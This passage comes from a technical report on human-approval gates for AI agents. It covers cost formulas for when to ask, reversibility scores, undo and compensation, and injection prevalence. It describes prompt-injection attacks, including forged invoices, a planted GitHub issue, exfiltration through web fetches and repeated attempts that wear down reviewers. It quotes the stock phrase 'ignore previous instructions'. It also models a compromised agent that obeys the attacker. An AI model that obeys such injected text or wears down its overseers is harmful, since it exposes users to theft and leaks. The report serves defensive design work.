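(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *p*(1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)*L* − *c*

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that asking is better when

***p*·*h*·(1 − *r*)·*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*V***

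The left side is the loss the reviewer is expected to prevent, and the right side is the burden of the request plus the value of wanted actions the reviewer wrongly stops.

Exposure raises *p*, and irreversibility lowers *r*. The formula multiplies *p* by (1 − *r*), so the combined rule is right that asking is most valuable when both conditions hold. But a large enough *L* can justify asking even when *p* is small, and a reviewer with a catch rate near zero is never worth asking.

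Rules of this kind are much older than AI agents. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) derives one for robots that diagnose their own failures and traces it to Howard's work on the value of information. With the costs in its example, a robot should ask a person if its diagnosis is right 40% of the time and act if it is right 80% of the time. If a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask whenever its accuracy is below 82%, but if a question costs 10 units, it should never ask.

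*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a closely related formula for software that reads figures from financial documents. Under it, a person should review a figure when its probability of being correct, *q*, is below 1 − *r*ₕ − *c*/*L*, where *r*ₕ is the chance that the figure is still wrong after the review. This single error rate replaces both *h* and *f*. If *r*ₕ and *c*/*L* add up to 1 or more, a review isn't worthwhile, no matter how doubtful the figure is.

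With a perfect reviewer (*h* = 1 and *f* = 0) and no chance of recovery, the condition simplifies to *p* > *c*/*L*. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies this simpler choice for agents based on language models, which must estimate their own chance of being right. An agent that consistently overestimates that chance will ask too rarely, even with the correct threshold. An attacker's email can cause this error. The gate should therefore estimate *p* from things the email can't change, such as the context's label and whether the payee is already on record, rather than from the agent's own confidence.

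### One payment, two reviewers

Suppose the inbox assistant proposes to pay the printer's $2,300 invoice to a new account. All numbers here are illustrative. One such payment in 200 is fraudulent (*p* = 0.5%), and the firm recovers 20% of a fraudulent payment on average (*r* = 0.2). A fraudulent payment therefore loses $1,840 on average, so paying without asking has an expected loss of $9.20. Paying a genuine invoice on time saves the firm $100 worth of fees and trouble, and the owner wrongly refuses 2% of genuine invoices.

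The owner can either glance at the request and click, or phone the printer on a number from last year's contract.

| | Glance | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, *h* | 10% | 90% |
| Cost of the request, *c* | $1 | $4 |
| Expected loss prevented, *p*·*h*·(1 − *r*)·*L* | $0.92 | $8.28 |
| Total cost of asking, *c* + (1 − *p*)·*f*·*V* | $2.99 | $5.99 |
| Better choice | Pay without asking | Ask |

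The action and the risk are the same in both columns, but the agent should ask only the careful owner. Asking that owner costs twice as much in total but prevents nine times as much loss.

If the owner only glances at requests, dropping the request saves about $2 per payment, but most of the $9.20 risk exists with or without it. The formula compares asking with acting and doesn't cover better ways to ask. Requiring the owner to confirm the account by phone would help this firm more than dropping the request. Refusing all such payments would be the worst choice, because it would give up $99.50 of expected value to avoid a $9.20 loss.

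Solving the condition for *p* gives the probability above which asking is worthwhile:

*p*\* = (*c* + *f*·*V*) / (*h*·(1 − *r*)·*L* + *f*·*V*)

For the phone call this is about 0.36%, and for the glance about 1.6%. Now suppose the assistant hasn't opened the mail yet and wants to pay $2,300 in rent to the landlord's usual account, with a 0.05% chance of a mistake. It shouldn't ask even the careful owner, which matches the combined rule. If the payment were instead a $60,000 deposit on new premises, with the other numbers unchanged, a phone call costing about $6 in total would prevent an expected loss of $21.60. The assistant should then ask, although no stranger's text is involved and the combined rule would let the payment through.

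The cost *c* should also include the effect on later requests. In Turan's model, if the owner is already past capacity, one more request lowers the catch rate for each later request by two percentage points. For a payment like the printer's, that drop costs about $0.18. Over 20 more such payments, it adds $3.68 to the cost of asking, which is enough to reverse the answer for the phone call too.

These quantities are all uncertain. The recoverable share depends on the bank and on how quickly someone notices, the catch rate has to come from experiments with people, and *p* is no longer a stable frequency once an attacker can choose when to attack. The formula is more useful for finding which quantities a decision depends on than for computing an exact answer.

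### A simulation of review after exposure

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a rule that combines severity with exposure. They gave each tool a severity from 0 to 10: 3 for writing a file, 5 for sending an email, 7 for deleting a file, 8 for running a system command or posting data to a website, and 9 for changing a configuration or a machine's settings. Sending out confidential data counts as 10. A tool call with a severity of 8 or more always needs approval, and in a tainted session the threshold falls to 3.

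Their simulated reviewer has a catch rate of

*h* = 0.9 · max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*b*) · 0.93ᵏ

where *b* is the average number of requests per ordinary task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and requests. The middle factor represents fatigue, and the last one represents the effect of repeated requests. At 0.57 requests per task, the reviewer catches about 75% of harmful calls at first and 36% after ten earlier attempts.

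The hardest test used a compromised model, which always obeys the attacker and tries every attack available. The harm of a run is the severity of the worst unauthorized call that got through, and the table gives the average harm. Actions rated 8 or higher count as severe.

| Defense | Runs with a successful attack | Runs with a severe action | Average harm | Requests per ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
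| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |
| Marked text and a detector | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |
| Fixed policy | 23% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fixed policy, approval from severity 8 | 23% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Fixed policy, approval from severity 8, or from 3 if tainted | 9% | 0% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| The same approvals without a policy | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |

Asking about severe calls prevented no additional harm, because the fixed policy had already blocked all the harmful ones. Lowering the threshold after exposure reduced the remaining harm from 0.69 to 0.26.

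That gain came entirely from reviewing file writes. When Aljumaily and colleagues raised the threshold for tainted sessions from 3 to 5, so that the gate still held emails but let file writes through, the harm returned to 0.69. The remaining attacks used permitted writes to put false information in reports. A gate that held only irreversible actions would probably have let these writes through too, since anyone with an earlier version can restore a file. A false report becomes hard to undo only when somebody acts on it. The simulation is therefore good evidence for taking exposure into account, but not for limiting human review to irreversible actions.

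Without a policy, the same reviewer rarely stopped the compromised model, which kept asking. Even with fatigue and the effect of repetition switched off, severe actions got through in 92.6% of runs. A reviewer who misses one harmful request in ten has a 90% chance of approving at least one of 22 such requests.

Capping the number of requests per run reduces the harm. If the gate automatically refuses everything after the first request, the harm without a policy falls from 10.00 to 2.25, and severe actions get through in 17.3% of runs. With two requests allowed, the harm is 4.40, and with eight it is 9.80. The one-request cap lowers the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. Behind the fixed policy, the same cap cuts the harm from 0.24 to 0.04 in that set of runs.

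All of these results depend on a simulated reviewer. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed its 90% starting rate, its fatigue and the effect of repetition rather than measuring them, and they never tested the approval gate with a real model or person. The fixed policy also had an advantage, because it permits the same actions that the simulation counts as authorized, while an actual firm's policy would have gaps. The comparison between the rows is more credible than any single number. This is especially true of the finding that review fails without a policy, since that requires only a reviewer who sometimes errs and an attacker who can keep trying.

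### A replay of recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their gate on the recorded actions of real agents. They used 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. Of these, 1,209 had no attack and 949 contained an injection. For each recorded call, they worked out whether a given gate would have asked a human.

The attack reached its goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the success to a particular action. Their gate asks about every action at R2 or above. It also has a session guard, which treats any call that can send data out as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless every destination is on an approved list. The researchers compared the gate with a simple rule that allows reading and asks before any change, and with a rule that asks only about severe actions.

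| Gate | Attack actions held, of 29 | Requests in the 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web retrieval treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The session guard held 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule and made nine more requests. The whole gain depends on how the guard treats web fetches. Fetching a page looks like reading, so the read/write rule allows it. But a page's address, like an image's, can carry a secret to an attacker's server, so the session guard treats a fetch as a possible leak once there is something to leak. When Waghmare and Sufi turned this off, the guard held 18 of the 29 attack actions, the same number as the read/write rule.

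The replay measures the benefit of adding the session's history to a gate that already considers effects. It doesn't test the strict combined rule, because the gate requests approval for irreversible actions whether or not the agent has read anything, and the guard reacts to any data the agent has read, trusted or untrusted. The number of requests rose slightly, so the replay doesn't support the hope that adding the history will save reviewers' attention.

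Holding an action for review also does not guarantee that it will be prevented. No reviewer saw the recorded agents' requests, and the agents never received a refusal, so the 29 out of 29 only counts how often a reviewer would have had the chance to stop an action.

The nine extra requests understate how many more requests many users would get with the session guard. About 95% of the requests in runs without an attack came from the customer service tasks, where both gates produced requests equally often. All 11 extra attack actions came from AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which the agent reads messages and web pages. In the 21 Slack runs without an attack, the session guard produced 47 requests, 38% more than the read/write rule's 34.

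## Actions that can be partly undone

A gate that holds only irreversible actions must be able to identify them. Whether many everyday actions can be undone depends on how much time has passed and who is trying to undo them.

### Everyday cases

Suppose the firm's mail program waits 30 seconds before it sends a message, and its file storage keeps deleted files in a bin for 30 days. The table shows what the firm could recover if the inbox assistant made a mistake.

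| Action | What comes back | Who can bring it back | Until when | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email, before it leaves | Everything | The sender | 30 seconds | Nothing |
| Email, after it leaves | A correct understanding, if a second message arrives in time | The sender | Until the recipient acts on it | The recipient has read the first message |
| Card payment | The money, if the firm wins a dispute | The bank that issued the card | A deadline, often a few months | Time spent on the dispute |
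| Instant transfer | The money, if someone returns or freezes it | The recipient or the recipient's bank | Until the recipient moves the money | Often the whole loss |
| Deleted file | The file | Anyone with access to the bin | 30 days, or until someone empties the bin | Whatever went wrong while the file was missing |
| Public post | The page as it was | The author | Any time | Copies, and what readers now know |

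The email's undo button doesn't recall anything. It works because the program is still holding the message.

If a firm's AI assistant pays by card, the card's issuer can reverse the charge, although it may decide that the firm authorized the payment because the firm's own assistant made it. An instant transfer of the same amount is normally final on arrival, so the firm depends on the recipient returning the money or a bank freezing it quickly. The firm's rights differ between countries and payment systems.

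Deleting a post restores the page, but anyone who read the post still has the information. *L3M* (2026), a design for agent software, has a separate tier for such cases, in which the harness can restore the agent's own state but outside people or systems may already have seen the effect.

A yes-or-no label hides most of these differences. The deleted file is recoverable on day 29 and gone on day 31. The threshold for asking a human uses a number instead, the share *r* of a loss that the user can recover. For an action with a recovery window, a rough estimate is

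*r* = (chance that someone notices within the window) × (share they can then get back)

Suppose the owner opens a folder every 90 days and the assistant deletes a file from it on a random day. If the bin keeps deleted files for 30 days, the chance that the owner looks in time is one in three, so *r* is only about 0.33 even though the bin can restore the file perfectly.

With the earlier figures for the printer's invoice, phoning the printer is worthwhile only if the firm expects to recover less than about 42% of a fraudulent payment. A call could therefore be worthwhile when the assistant pays the $2,300 by instant transfer, but not when it pays by card.

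### A score for reversibility

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a reversibility score from 0 to 1. A human curator lists in advance what would undo each tool's effects. Software makes the decision without a language model. When an agent proposes a call that changes something, the software searches this list for a complete sequence of undo steps, starting from the latest action, and checks any conditions against the current database.

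In the table, *w* is the curator's confidence in an entry, and ℓ is the share of value that undoing the action would lose.

| Tier | What the curator has recorded | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|
| T1, exact inverse | Another tool restores the old value exactly | *w* |
| T2, reversible within a limit | The action can be undone while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
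| T3, compensable | Another tool offsets the effect at a known kind of cost | *w*(1 − ℓ) |
| T4, consumed | The action uses up something for good, such as a single-use certificate | 0 |
| T5, external effect | The action reaches someone outside, for example by email | 0 |

A sequence is as reversible as its weakest step. If φ(*u*) is the score of step *u*, the score of a sequence π is

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over all steps *u* in π

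The gate refuses a call if it finds no complete undo sequence or if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose an AI travel agent is about to book a $400 flight with a $40 cancellation fee. The curator has recorded that canceling compensates for booking, with a confidence of 0.95, and has set the loss for this kind of fee at 0.10. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so the gate allows the booking. With a loss of 0.20, the score would be 0.76 and the gate would block it. If the agent proposed booking the flight and emailing the itinerary to a client as one sequence, the email would score 0, and so would the whole sequence.

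A score of 0.80 can mean either that undoing a step costs a fifth of its value or that the curator is only 80% confident that it can be undone at all. A user may accept a known fee but want to be asked when recovery is doubtful.

The minimum also doesn't reflect how losses add up. Ten such bookings in one sequence still score 0.855, although canceling them all would cost $400. POLAR adds up losses only to choose between recovery plans that have already passed.

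Among 979 plans that passed, the score was always 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 or 0.81. The two lower values belonged to compensable plans, so a threshold of 0.90 would have rejected all of those plans, about a third of the total.

### Results on customer service tasks

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench with six models in three domains. For each model in each domain, they attempted 150 runs with the gate and 150 without it. The table shows how the gate changed the mean task reward, which ranges from 0 to 1.

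| Domain | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Nemotron-9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Retail | −0.10 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Telecom | +0.04 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.06 |

Reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. It fell in 5 of the 6 that used GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3.5-27B, the two models that did best on airline and retail tasks without the gate. Even these two are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Some of the smaller changes are unreliable because errors ended more than half of Gemini's retail runs.

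In retail, the gate mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are often what the customer wants. It blocked 150 returns attempted by GPT-OSS-120B alone. POLAR's guide for curators also gives transferring a customer to a human agent as an example of an external effect, so under the strict rule the gate would block the agent from handing a case to a person.

The airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a further test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues let the gate accept only exact inverses. The airline list has none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Blocking changes can raise the score of a weak agent that often makes wrong ones, whatever the reason for blocking them.

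Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm either. The log contains 1,745 blocked decisions, but nobody labeled which of them would have hurt anyone.

All these results are for a gate that refuses, but POLAR also has a version that asks the user. It searches the user's last three messages for words such as "yes", "sure" or "ok", and allows the call if it finds one. A user who had just said "ok" to something else could therefore approve an irreversible action by accident. Kang and colleagues withheld the reward comparison for this version because their records conflicted, so the study doesn't show whether a graded score helps an agent decide when to ask.

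### Attempts to undo real changes

POLAR predicts an undo sequence but never carries it out. Waghmare and Sufi carried out recoveries on test files, code projects, databases and browser pages. Their file and database tests showed that restoring a saved state can erase a colleague's later work. A simple guard restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. This protected the later work in every test, but it left the agent's mistake in place for someone to fix by hand.

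Git's documented undo for a commit failed in a less obvious way. While Git is combining two lines of work, it keeps markers showing that a merge is in progress. In Waghmare and Sufi's test, the agent committed during a merge and the researchers then reversed the commit. This restored the files, the staged changes and the project's latest version, but not the markers. Someone checking the files would have thought the recovery had worked.

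In another test, a contributor made a commit after the agent had made its own. The usual command for undoing the latest commit then removed the contributor's commit from the project's history and kept the agent's. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the latest avoided the error.

The database tool made each update permanent before it reported back, so the database's rollback command could no longer undo it. Recovery was possible only if the harness had saved the old value beforehand. The harness could then write that value back, provided the row hadn't changed again.

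Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons, was lost in all three. A page that saved every keystroke locally restored the full draft in all three browsers. The researchers ran the browsers in different ways, so the difference between Safari and the other two may not be due to the browser itself.

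Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, so we can't use them to estimate how often undo fails in general. But the failures do show that a gate shouldn't lower an action's class merely because an undo command exists. Someone needs to have tried that command in the conditions where the agent will work.

### Saving the earlier state

An agent can ask less often if its developers make more of its actions reversible. The most direct way is to copy whatever the agent is about to change. *L3M* does this for files by saving the old contents before each write and grouping the copies by turn, so it can undo a whole turn at once. *Planarian* (2026) takes snapshots of an agent's local and remote environment that a user or the agent can return to.

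*STRATUS*, a system of agents that repairs failures in cloud services, makes reversibility a condition for acting. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, allow only actions that have an undo, and they turn some destructive actions into recoverable ones. For example, a file deletion becomes a move to a backup volume. A repair then goes through these steps:

1. The system records the current state and how severe the failure is, based on alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity.
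2. The agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. If the failure is no more severe than before, the changes stay. Otherwise a separate undo agent restores the recorded state.

The guarantee that a repair never leaves the service worse off holds only if one agent at a time can change the system, the undo restores the recorded state exactly, and the number of commands is limited. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo remains difficult when actions affect outside systems. The severity measure covers only the service's health, so a leaked customer file wouldn't trigger an undo.

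Running on GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems when it could undo a failed attempt before retrying. It solved three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. Undo therefore made the agent more capable as well as safer, because a failed repair no longer interfered with the next one.

However, saved copies may not spare an ordinary user many requests. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for relying on a private copy. Counting these as restorable removed 14 requests from runs with an injection, but only one of the 1,904 requests in runs without an injection. The gate still held all 29 attack actions. The replay applied the method only to additions to files, and most requests came from customer service tasks, where the agent changes records that other people rely on.

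### Delaying and staging

When nobody can reverse an effect, the harness can sometimes postpone it. The assistant can leave a reply in the drafts folder, or schedule the printer's payment for its due date instead of paying at once. Until the reply is sent or the payment goes out, canceling it takes almost no effort.

An agent should leave the steps it can't undo until last. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a reference page for software designers, lists sending an email or making a payout too early as a typical error, because later steps may fail and the sender can't retract it. For example, an assistant that has to book a venue, order food and invite 40 people should send the invitations last.

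Delay works only if the action has no outside effect during the wait and the agent can't shorten the wait. Someone also has to look at the pending action, or new information has to arrive. A two-day hold on the printer's payment achieves nothing if the owner is away and the firm's software never checks the account number again.

A hold also lets a payment go through if the owner does nothing, whereas an approval gate would block it. Holds are therefore a good replacement for approval requests that the owner would nearly always grant, but a poor one for a $60,000 deposit, which the firm should want the owner to approve explicitly.

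### Compensating actions

Compensation means trying to offset an action after it has happened. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed it for databases, where a long transaction could keep others waiting by holding on to the data it needed. They split the long transaction into shorter ones so that other work can run between them. The system guarantees that either all of the parts finish or compensating transactions make up for the parts that did.

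The steps *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on have compensating steps *C*₁, *C*₂, *C*₃ and so on. If *T*₃ fails, the system runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁, in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to groups of agents. In its travel example, one agent books a flight and another books a hotel. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the hotel. The system records which steps depend on which, so it compensates only for those the failure affects.

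Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) gives the example of a customer who returns a purchase. The sale may already have led the shop to reorder the item from its supplier and add the customer to a mailing list. The return reverses the sale, but someone has to decide whether to cancel the order and remove the name. The customer may also get store credit instead of money. Zhai and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the cost of compensation once a compensable action turns out to conflict with what the user wants. This result follows almost directly from their definition of "compensable".

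A saga needs a compensating action for every step that might need reversing, and the details needed to run that action, such as a booking number. Korth and colleagues add that compensation must finish once it has started, because a partial refund doesn't help. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), reversing one agent's steps may also require coordination with the others when several agents work at once.

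The agent must also know whether its action took effect. Suppose a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. An agent that retries without checking will pay twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this failure on 12 workflows with two small Llama models, running each task with and without the lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but recovered correctly in only 46.7% of those tasks when the confirmation was lost. When the harness retried automatically, it duplicated an external effect in 53.3% of trials.

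A unique key attached to each request solves this if the receiving service records the key and ignores repeats. In the three workflows where the service did so, recovery always succeeded and no action ran twice. Sah and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary success and recovery with commercial models. They also identify failure during compensation as a separate danger, but haven't tested it.

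Agents create a problem that the sagas of 1987 didn't have. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs, and the model may make them up. An attacker could also exploit this reliance on the model. If the model takes a refund's account number from a context that includes a stranger's email, the refund is as exposed to attack as the original payment. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization for any compensation. An approval gate should likewise treat a refund or cancellation as a new tool call, with its own class and label.

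Users also need to know which steps an undo won't reverse. TaskVM, a system by Yang and colleagues for agents that operate ordinary apps, previews a rollback and marks the effects it can't offset automatically. In tests that required restoring an earlier state, it succeeded in four of six trials. The two comparison agents failed all eight of their trials because they had no restore function.

### When an attacker plans around recovery

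The estimate of *r* for the deleted file assumed that the deletion happened on a random day, but an attacker can choose the day. A forged invoice that arrives before a long weekend leaves the owner less time to use any recovery window. The attacker can also lower the chance that anyone notices, for example with the filter that hides the bank's alerts. A firm that estimates *r* from its own past mistakes will therefore overestimate how much it can recover from an attack.

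A backup also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. If the assistant can empty the bin, an attacker who uses an email to make it delete a file can also make it empty the bin, so the file is lost within seconds instead of staying recoverable for 30 days. The harness should make the copies with access rights that the agent doesn't have. Storing them separately also protects against accidents. In an experiment described in *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), an agent system that kept its recovery records in the same process as everything else lost every session in which that process failed.

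Steps that are reversible one at a time can be irreversible together. Suppose the firm has a customer list and one backup copy. The owner can undo either deletion alone, by restoring the list from the backup or by making a new backup from the list. After both deletions, neither can be recovered. A gate that scored each deletion's reversibility in advance would give both a high score, so taking the minimum of the two scores would not reveal the combined loss.

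Disclosure can work the same way. The assistant shares an empty folder with an outsider, which the owner can reverse by unsharing it. Later the assistant moves the customer list into that folder, which looks like routine filing. Once the outsider opens the list, nobody can undo the disclosure. An attacker could request the two steps in separate emails, days apart.

The planning definition of reversibility covers both examples because it makes reversibility depend on the state in which the agent acts. Once the backup is gone, deleting the list is irreversible. A gate can detect this change if it reclassifies the action on every call and its record of the current state includes backups and sharing settings. POLAR's conditions for T2 actions work this way, but only where the curator thought to write one.

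Recovery can itself cause harm. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, warns that an agent that replays its steps after a restart can repeat irreversible actions. If a snapshot includes permissions, restoring it may bring back access that the owner has since withdrawn. Of the 435 works surveyed, 27 offered a way to roll back, and none tested whether an agent could reverse a tool's effects after its authority had lapsed.

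An approval gate that allows some actions because they can be undone should protect the means of undoing them. If an agent has read content that an attacker may control, the gate should require human approval before the agent deletes a backup, empties a recycle bin, shortens a retention period or silences an alert, even if the owner could reverse that step within seconds.

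## Inputs that an attacker controls only sometimes

The inbox assistant reads strangers' mail in nearly every session, so a gate triggered by exposure to it pauses nearly every consequential action after the first email. Almost all of that mail is harmless, so the owner might reasonably want a rule that interrupts only when an attack is likely. Such a rule requires a rough estimate of how often attacks occur.

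### How common injected instructions are

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They reviewed the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. At that rate, an agent that read 100 random pages a day would encounter a page with an injection roughly every 3.4 years.

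Few of these injections could have hurt an agent's user. Two more search services brought the total to 15,387. More than half were instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. Others were copyright claims or attempts to expose bots. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets, and 157 contained commands such as deleting a database. Models also rarely followed the injections. When 13 models summarized pages containing 100 of them, each in four formats, they did so in 81 of 5,200 runs.

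Google found similar results when it scanned the same web archive for *AI threats in the wild* (2026). The scan found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions meant to keep AI agents away. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but from a small base that Google doesn't quantify.

Both scans searched for known phrases, so they miss attacks with new wording. They also miss pages behind a login and injections that sites show only to AI agents. An agent also doesn't read pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the most popular sites and higher ones on some job boards and shops. An attacker who wanted to rob a particular firm would probably email it, and a web crawl wouldn't record that.

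Evidence about email is thinner. Microsoft (2026) searched its customers' mail for invisible Unicode characters that can carry instructions to an AI model. At first it found mostly harmless leftovers from mail software and researchers' tests. On February 9 the count jumped to more than 1.3 million messages in a day, but the messages it sampled contained no hidden instructions. Spammers were using the characters to split words such as "funding" so that filters wouldn't recognize them.

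Attackers have used email in practice, as in the invoice campaign of October 2026. TechInformed also reports that the security company Proofpoint found hidden instructions in a fake Gmail password notice. These cases show that the danger exists, but not what share of all mail is hostile.

### An attacker chooses where to strike

Even an accurate attack rate would describe only the past, under the rules in force at the time. Once a firm stops checking some kind of action, attackers have a reason to use it.

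Suppose the firm receives 800 invoices a year from known suppliers, each for $2,300. Once every five years, an attacker takes over a supplier's email account and sends a forged invoice. As before, each phone call costs about $6 in total and catches 90% of forgeries, and the firm recovers a fifth of any money it loses.

At the past rate, calling about every invoice would cost $4,800 a year and prevent an expected loss of only $331. Expected-loss reasoning therefore favors paying known suppliers without a call. But the rate can change. If attackers send *a* forged invoices a year through this unchecked route, the probability that any one invoice is forged is

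*p* = *a* / (800 + *a*)

Calling becomes worthwhile when *p* exceeds about 0.36%, which takes only three forgeries a year.

The worst case is the most an attacker could take if they knew the rule and chose the amount. The table compares three rules under one attack, a single forged invoice for $60,000.

| When the owner phones the supplier | Calls a year | Cost of the calls | Expected yearly loss at the past rate | Expected loss from the $60,000 forgery |
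|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $0 | $368 | $48,000 |
| For every invoice | 800 | $4,800 | $37 | $4,800 |
| When the account number has changed | 40 | $240 | $37 | $4,800 |

The last rule protects the firm just as well as calling about everything does, at a twentieth of the cost. It works because an attacker who wants the money has to change the account number, however convincing the rest of the email is. The owner can safely leave an action unchecked if an attacker would gain little from controlling it completely.

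Attackers don't need to know the rule in advance, because they can try many times. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which 839 participants submitted 208,095 different attacks, about 248 each, to try to make an email assistant call a tool without authorization. Willison calls a filter that stops 99% of attempts "effectively worthless" for security. If its errors were independent, an attacker making 248 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

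A small firm can estimate fairly well how often mass phishing emails will arrive from how often they arrived in the past, because most criminals who send them won't study one firm's payment rules. Past frequencies are a poor guide to what an attacker will do after breaking into a supplier's mailbox.

### Trust scores

A trust score is an estimate, usually by a trained model, of how likely an input or a session is to be safe. The gate could let the assistant act alone when the score is good and ask the owner otherwise. If a detector catches a share *h* of attacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless cases, the share of its alarms that are real is

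*p*·*h* / (*p*·*h* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

When attacks are rare (*p* is small), most alarms are false. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), 89% of one detector's alarms were correct when a tenth of the inputs were injections. At one injection per 1,000 inputs, only 7% of its alarms would be correct.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, far more than a firm is likely to see in practice. They also tested their own detectors, which read the records of finished sessions. One of these ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one.

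A detector may also stop working when the agent gets new tools or tasks. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another, though one of them was nearly perfect when trained and tested on that second benchmark.

False alarms waste the owner's time, but scoring a real attack as safe is more dangerous. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that the attacks detectors missed were no weaker than the ones they caught. For two production detectors, 39% to 44% of the missed attacks succeeded against the target model, compared with 37% to 46% of the caught attacks.

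A bad score can therefore justify asking a human about an action the gate would otherwise allow, but an irreversible action shouldn't skip the check because its score is good.

### A known sender with a hijacked account

Trusting people the firm already knows can still fail, although it seems more reliable than scoring text. Email authentication can prove that a message came through the supplier's account, but an attacker who controls the account also passes. Reputation has a similar weakness, as the spam that Microsoft found went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service whose servers already had a good reputation.

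The gate can still use the sender's identity for small decisions. If the printer asks to move a delivery from Tuesday to Wednesday, the assistant can change the calendar and report the change, since a false request would cause little harm. If the printer sends a new account number, the assistant needs to confirm it through another channel, because an attacker may also be answering the printer's email.

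Yan and colleagues also suggest comparing the proposed action with an alternative. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to transfer money to account C. Their controller pays account B, so the task gets done and the attack fails. The inbox assistant could likewise pay the printer's old account and tell the owner about the requested change, and a hijacker would gain nothing. If the printer really had changed banks, the payment might bounce or arrive late, but that is easier to fix than a theft. However, the controller learns its choices from examples, so a firm that wanted certainty would have to make paying the old account a fixed rule.

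### A shared document with one outside editor

Suppose five employees and an outside accountant can edit the firm's payment schedule. A strict rule labels the whole document untrusted, so the owner has to approve every payment on it. If the software keeps an edit history, it can label each row separately, and the owner only has to approve the rows the accountant changed.

The label should apply to a whole row as soon as an outsider changes anything in it, not only to the words the outsider typed. If an outside accountant deletes the word "disputed" next to an invoice, none of the remaining words are the accountant's, but the assistant would now read the row as an instruction to pay. The label will still miss text that an employee pastes in from a stranger, because the history will record it as the employee's own.

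The assistant could also work from the last version that only employees had edited, and show the owner a list of the accountant's changes. The owner could then review that list once instead of answering a separate request for each payment. This works better for a schedule that changes once a week than for one that the accountant edits all day.

### A code repository open to public comments

On GitHub, anyone can report a problem with a public repository (the store of a project's files) by opening an issue. Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on a user with one public and one private repository. The attacker plants instructions in an issue on the public repository, and they take effect when the owner makes an ordinary request that leads the agent to read the issue.

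GitHub (2025) responded to such risks by adding a lockdown mode to the server that connects agents to its site. According to GitHub's documentation, in public repositories an agent in lockdown mode sees only issues and comments whose authors have push access, meaning permission to change the project's code. This is the same idea as the filter on Meta's coding agent.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* described an early proposal for this filter as "interesting but crude", because it would probably hide many useful contributions. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public would see almost none of them. Aikido, a security company, reported that malicious users could also bypass the filter in versions of the server up to 1.0.2, which could wrongly determine who had push access. Version 1.0.3 fixed the flaw.

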